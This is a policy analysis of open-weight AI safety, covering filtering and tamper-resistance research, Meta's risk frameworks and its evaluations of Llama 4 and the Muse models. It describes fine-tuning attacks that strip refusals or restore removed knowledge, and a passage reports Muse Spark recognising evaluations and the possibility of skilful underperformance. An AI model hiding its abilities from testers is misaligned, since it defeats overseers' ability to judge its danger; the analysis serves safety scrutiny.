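Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and trained models to be worse at the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data, but at regular intervals during the main training they used some of it to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to fine-tune the model until it predicted medical writing as well as an unfiltered model.

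| Protection | Text needed, model with 113 million weights | Text needed, model with 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

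In the larger model, suppression during training made the attacker use about 20 times as much text as filtering alone did, up from 3 times in the smaller one. The larger model lost little general ability, though its knowledge of biology suffered somewhat. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text originally used to train it. The largest of these models is also much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that size.

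Researchers also dispute how much of filtering's success is real. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. They then took a filtered model trained by O'Brien and colleagues and, with little computation, rewrote its weights in a way that left its answers unchanged but made it learn the missing material faster. After the same short period of fine-tuning, it did as well as the unfiltered model on the questions used for training.

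Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the weights were written, but their figures support a weaker claim. On questions the models had not seen in fine-tuning, the filtered model reached 45% without rewriting and 54% with it, while the unfiltered model reached 60%. Rewriting the weights therefore removed more than half of filtering's advantage, but not clearly all of it. They ran only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 in the original study, and repeated each test three times.

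It is also unclear how much resistance to thousands of training steps protects a model in practice. Casper and colleagues point out that an attacker might run that many steps in minutes for tens of dollars. Finding suitable training text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but they say nobody has established how much it would hinder an attacker.

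## What Meta tested before its releases of 2025 and 2026

### Llama 4 and Meta's first framework

In February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4, Meta published the kind of written policy that Patel had wished for. In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) lists catastrophic outcomes that it wants to prevent and scenarios that could lead to them. In one scenario, an AI system breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help. In another, a small group with little skill learns enough to carry out the laboratory work for a known biological weapon. Meta then assigns each model a level of risk:

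- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta may release it.
- **High:** the model gives significant uplift, and Meta will not release it unless it can reduce the risk to moderate.
- **Critical:** the model would make possible a scenario that could not happen without it. If Meta cannot mitigate the risk, it stops development.

Meta set no numerical limits, because it thought the science of testing was not yet good enough to support them. Senior managers make the final judgement.

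The framework met part of Mowshowitz's demand. Meta committed to testing models with the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might add, but the framework's main text does not discuss attackers who retrain a model. Most of its example safeguards, such as filters and blocks on certain countries, work only if Meta controls the weights. The remaining example, releasing a model in stages, gives others time to prepare but does not restrain anyone who has the weights.

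Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Mowshowitz had worried about this generation since Llama 2. In the model card, Meta describes expert-designed tests of whether the model could help with chemical or biological attacks. Meta also concludes there that Llama 4 adds no risk that could plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. Meta does not seem to have reported a serious attempt to fine-tune the model for harm, since Casper and colleagues knew of no such test except OpenAI's.

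Llama 4 was also weaker than Meta had advertised. The newsletter Understanding AI reports Mowshowitz's observation that the model performed "mid" or "less than mid" on just about every independent benchmark. A weak model is less likely to be dangerous, so Llama 4 was probably safe for much the same reason as Llama 3.1, however good or bad Meta's tests were.

### Muse Spark stays closed

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability, that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Nine months later, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, without releasing the weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg said the Muse family would also include open models.

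Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published that April, rates the model on three kinds of risk. Meta rated the model "moderate or lower" for hacking and for loss of control, which covers failures of people's ability to evaluate and monitor an AI system. For chemical and biological weapons, it rated the model "high" before safeguards and "moderate or lower" after them.

The high rating meant that Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to one of its attack scenarios. The model scored well above human experts on some tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Meta also found direct evidence of abilities that could help someone acquire, produce or release a harmful agent.

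Meta used a helpful-only version for some tests, as Mowshowitz had asked in 2024. It did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that users would not have the weights. That is reasonable for a closed model, but it means the second rating applies only while the weights stay private. Meta reduced the risk with refusals, systems that detect persistent misuse, and monitoring of what users do over long periods. In one test, the deployed system refused 98% of dangerous biology questions. If Meta published the weights, the monitoring would stop and users could train away the refusals. The rating before safeguards would then be the better guide to the danger, though it might be too low if fine-tuning added to the model's abilities.

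A model can also distort a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised this at a higher rate than any other model it had observed. Meta then checked 20 evaluations and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in three, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta acknowledged that behavioural tests alone cannot rule out that a model is underperforming skilfully enough to make its results look credible.

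The high rating would have been a good reason to keep Muse Spark closed, but it is not clear that it was Meta's reason. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. By then Meta had launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. Wang's remark describes a general policy and does not explain the April decision. Meta may also have had a commercial motive, since Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that the financial case for openness would change if the model itself became the product.

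By July 2026 Meta could no longer rule out a high rating for hacking either. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) shows that the updated model solved 92.9% of the hacking puzzles in the Cybench benchmark, up from 65.4% for the first version. The updated model's success rate was only 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, a much harder test. Meta again tested a helpful-only version and again relied partly on monitoring users to reduce the risk to moderate.

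### What the 2026 framework requires for open weights

Meta had replaced its policy in April with a second version, which it said in its announcement applied to both open and closed models. The new version is stricter about how Meta tests open-weight models, but it also changes the consequences of a high rating.

| | February 2025 framework | 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| After a high rating | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | Release once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
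| What an attacker might add | Tools and scaffolding | Tools and scaffolding, plus fine-tuning if the weights are public |
| Which catastrophes count | Those not already possible with existing tools | Those not already possible without general-purpose AI |

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* commits the company to training a model in the relevant dangerous subjects before publishing its weights, to estimate the upper limit of what the model could do. This is very close to what Mowshowitz had asked for and to what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Meta also commits to testing its safeguards against attackers who can retrain the model, and to updating its safety report if it opens a model it previously kept closed.

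Meta commits to releasing a high-risk model only if its safeguards can withstand realistic attacks. For example, it says a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the requests in a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% under a typical range of attacks. A hosted model can meet this standard, but Meta does not spell out that an open-weight model would have to meet it even after fine-tuning. The tamper-resistant safeguards tried so far have not withstood fine-tuning for long.

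A strict reading of the framework seems to rule out openly releasing any model that Meta rates as high risk before safeguards, unless Meta finds much stronger safeguards or removes the dangerous knowledge from the model. Meta keeps some discretion, because it judges which attacks are realistic and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Zuckerberg's essay of August 2026

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026), Zuckerberg makes a broader case for distributing AI widely, arguing that safety depends on a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than they are now. He reasons similarly that one person with a uniquely capable hacking system could break into almost anything, but that if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair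 weaknesses.

This is a fuller version of Zuckerberg's 2024 argument, with one useful change. Mowshowitz had objected that equal tools do not necessarily favour the defender. Zuckerberg now says society must make sure defenders have more power and resources than attackers. He expects them to have more computing power and, in some cases, more advanced models. He also proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. Early access would help with software, but it would not help an organisation that is slow to install the repairs.

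Zuckerberg's case is weaker for biology. He calls for humility because there are few precedents. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused a major problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in hacking. He wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve treatments faster. If harmful cases begin to appear, he says, "we should adjust our strategy". But once the weights are public, Meta can adjust only its next release. The rarity of past attacks is also limited evidence about what would happen if many more people had expert help.

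Zuckerberg announced in the same essay that Meta would soon resume releasing open models. He said that he should not be the sole decision-maker, and that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. This could make it harder for managers to ignore a bad result, although Zuckerberg controls the company and so has great influence over who sits on its board. The value of this oversight also depends on which tests the criteria require, because a test of the wrong version would mislead the board.

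### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer, the first open model in Meta's Muse family, came out the same month. It has about 30 billion weights and is designed to run on consumer hardware. Meta trained it on the output of Muse Spark, and its licence lets people modify it freely. *Muse-Glimmer-30B*, a page by Unsloth, which makes tools for running and fine-tuning models, reproduces Meta's account of the tests.

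Meta said that Glimmer did not count as "Frontier AI" under its framework, because it was generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta still assessed Glimmer as a precaution and rated it "moderate or lower" for all three kinds of risk. If the definition compares models with Meta's own leading model, increasingly capable models could fall outside the framework as the leading model improves.

Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of the first Muse Spark, reasoning that Glimmer was broadly weaker. That inference is reasonable for the two models before anyone modifies them. But Meta had rated Muse Spark on the assumption that users lacked the weights, and had counted its monitoring for misuse as an additional protection against hacking. Neither applies to a model running on a user's own laptop. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss to hack, the model improved little,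 so fine-tuning might not have changed Glimmer's rating, but a direct test would have been better evidence.

Meta ran new tests for chemical and biological risks. It compared Glimmer with two open-weight models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, and with Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model from China. The last column shows the scores Meta reported for Muse Spark in April.

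| Test (% score) | Glimmer | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | Kimi K3 | Muse Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 37.0 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 48.0 | 49.7 |
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 50.6 | 45.9 | 58.9 | 54.4 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 59.6 | 55.7 |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 86.5 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Hazardous chemistry knowledge | 75.2 | 80.5 | 74.8 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Correcting laboratory procedures | 80.2 | 75.8 | 69.1 | 81.9 | 87.3 |

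Glimmer scored lower than Kimi K3 on every test and about the same as the models of its own size. Meta concluded that it was "unlikely to materially enable new threats". Separate tests on the practical obstacles that usually stop an attacker also produced a rating of moderate or lower.

These tests partly answer Mowshowitz's criticism because they measure knowledge, which barely changed when Dombrowski and colleagues removed a model's safeguards. The released version's score is therefore a fair guide to what a copy without safeguards would know, but a poorer guide to what someone could teach the model later or what it could do with a web browser and a patient user. Meta's account of Glimmer includes no test after fine-tuning, although Meta offered the full weights so that people could fine-tune the model.

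### Marginal risk as a release test

Meta's reasoning about Glimmer relies on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other tools and models. This measure makes sense because a developer that ignored it would give up the benefits of a release and prevent little harm. For example, someone who wants help with virology can already download Kimi K3 or Gemma 4, and Meta would not stop that person by withholding a weaker model.

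A model with low marginal risk can still be dangerous. In the table, Kimi K3 beats Muse Spark on three of the six tests, and Meta had rated Muse Spark's risk as high before safeguards. In April, Meta had compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the practical obstacles to an attack. The strongest of them scored 56.3% on the biological tasks, against 50.0% for Muse Spark, but did worse on the chemical ones. If Meta's high rating was right, people may already have been able to download models that deserved the same rating, so being weaker than those models is a modest standard.

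The standard can also loosen with each release. Suppose developers accept a release if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model on the virology test. Starting from Kimi K3's 48%, successive releases could score 51%, 54% and 57%, and the tenth could reach 78%. Each developer could truthfully say that its model had added little, even though the ten releases together had added 30 points. A fixed limit of 60% would rule out the fifth release.

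Under the 2025 version of Meta's framework, the control group in an uplift test can use the internet and "existing AI models". As those models improve, a new model must be increasingly capable to show any uplift. Under the 2026 version, Meta identifies catastrophes that would be impossible without general-purpose AI, so other companies' releases do not change the list. This is a better baseline, but Meta placed Glimmer outside the framework's definition of Frontier AI and justified its release largely by comparing it with other open models.

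A release can also add risk in ways that benchmark comparisons don't measure. Glimmer fits on a device with 24 gigabytes of memory, so people can use it without renting computers from a company that might notice what they are doing. A much larger model with better scores may be less useful to someone who wants to work unobserved. Glimmer's small size probably added little risk, since Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 were of similar size and already public.

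### Muse Spark Open

Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights, about 27 times as many as Glimmer, and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that open weights raise considerations of their own and that Meta therefore gave the model additional safety training.

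PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta engineers who work on the PyTorch software for training AI models, says that Meta used this training to make the model resist misuse on its own, without filters or other protections around it. This addresses one difference between a hosted model and a downloaded one, because an ordinary user who runs the model without filters will still meet refusals. It does not address users who change the weights. The same announcement says that PyTorch's tools supported fine-tuning from the first day.

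Meta says it evaluated Muse Spark Open under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full report later. It does not report a test after fine-tuning, or the model's rating before safeguards, in either announcement.

That second omission matters because Meta built Muse Spark Open on version 1.2, the successor to a version whose risk it could not bring below high in either biology or hacking without safeguards. Some of those safeguards worked only while Meta hosted the model. Meta may have found that the open version was less dangerous than its predecessor, changed the thresholds, or decided that the extra safety training was enough. The first would be a sound reason to release the model, but Mowshowitz's original objection would apply to the third.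 It is unclear from the announcements which of these happened, or whether Meta carried out the domain-specific training it had promised in April for models it was considering for open release.

Meta also differs from Mowshowitz over who should benefit from a release. Kitson reports that Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome foreign developers adopting its core principles. Mowshowitz's main objection to gpt-oss was that it would help Chinese companies catch up, so a test of a modified Muse Spark Open would not have addressed that objection.
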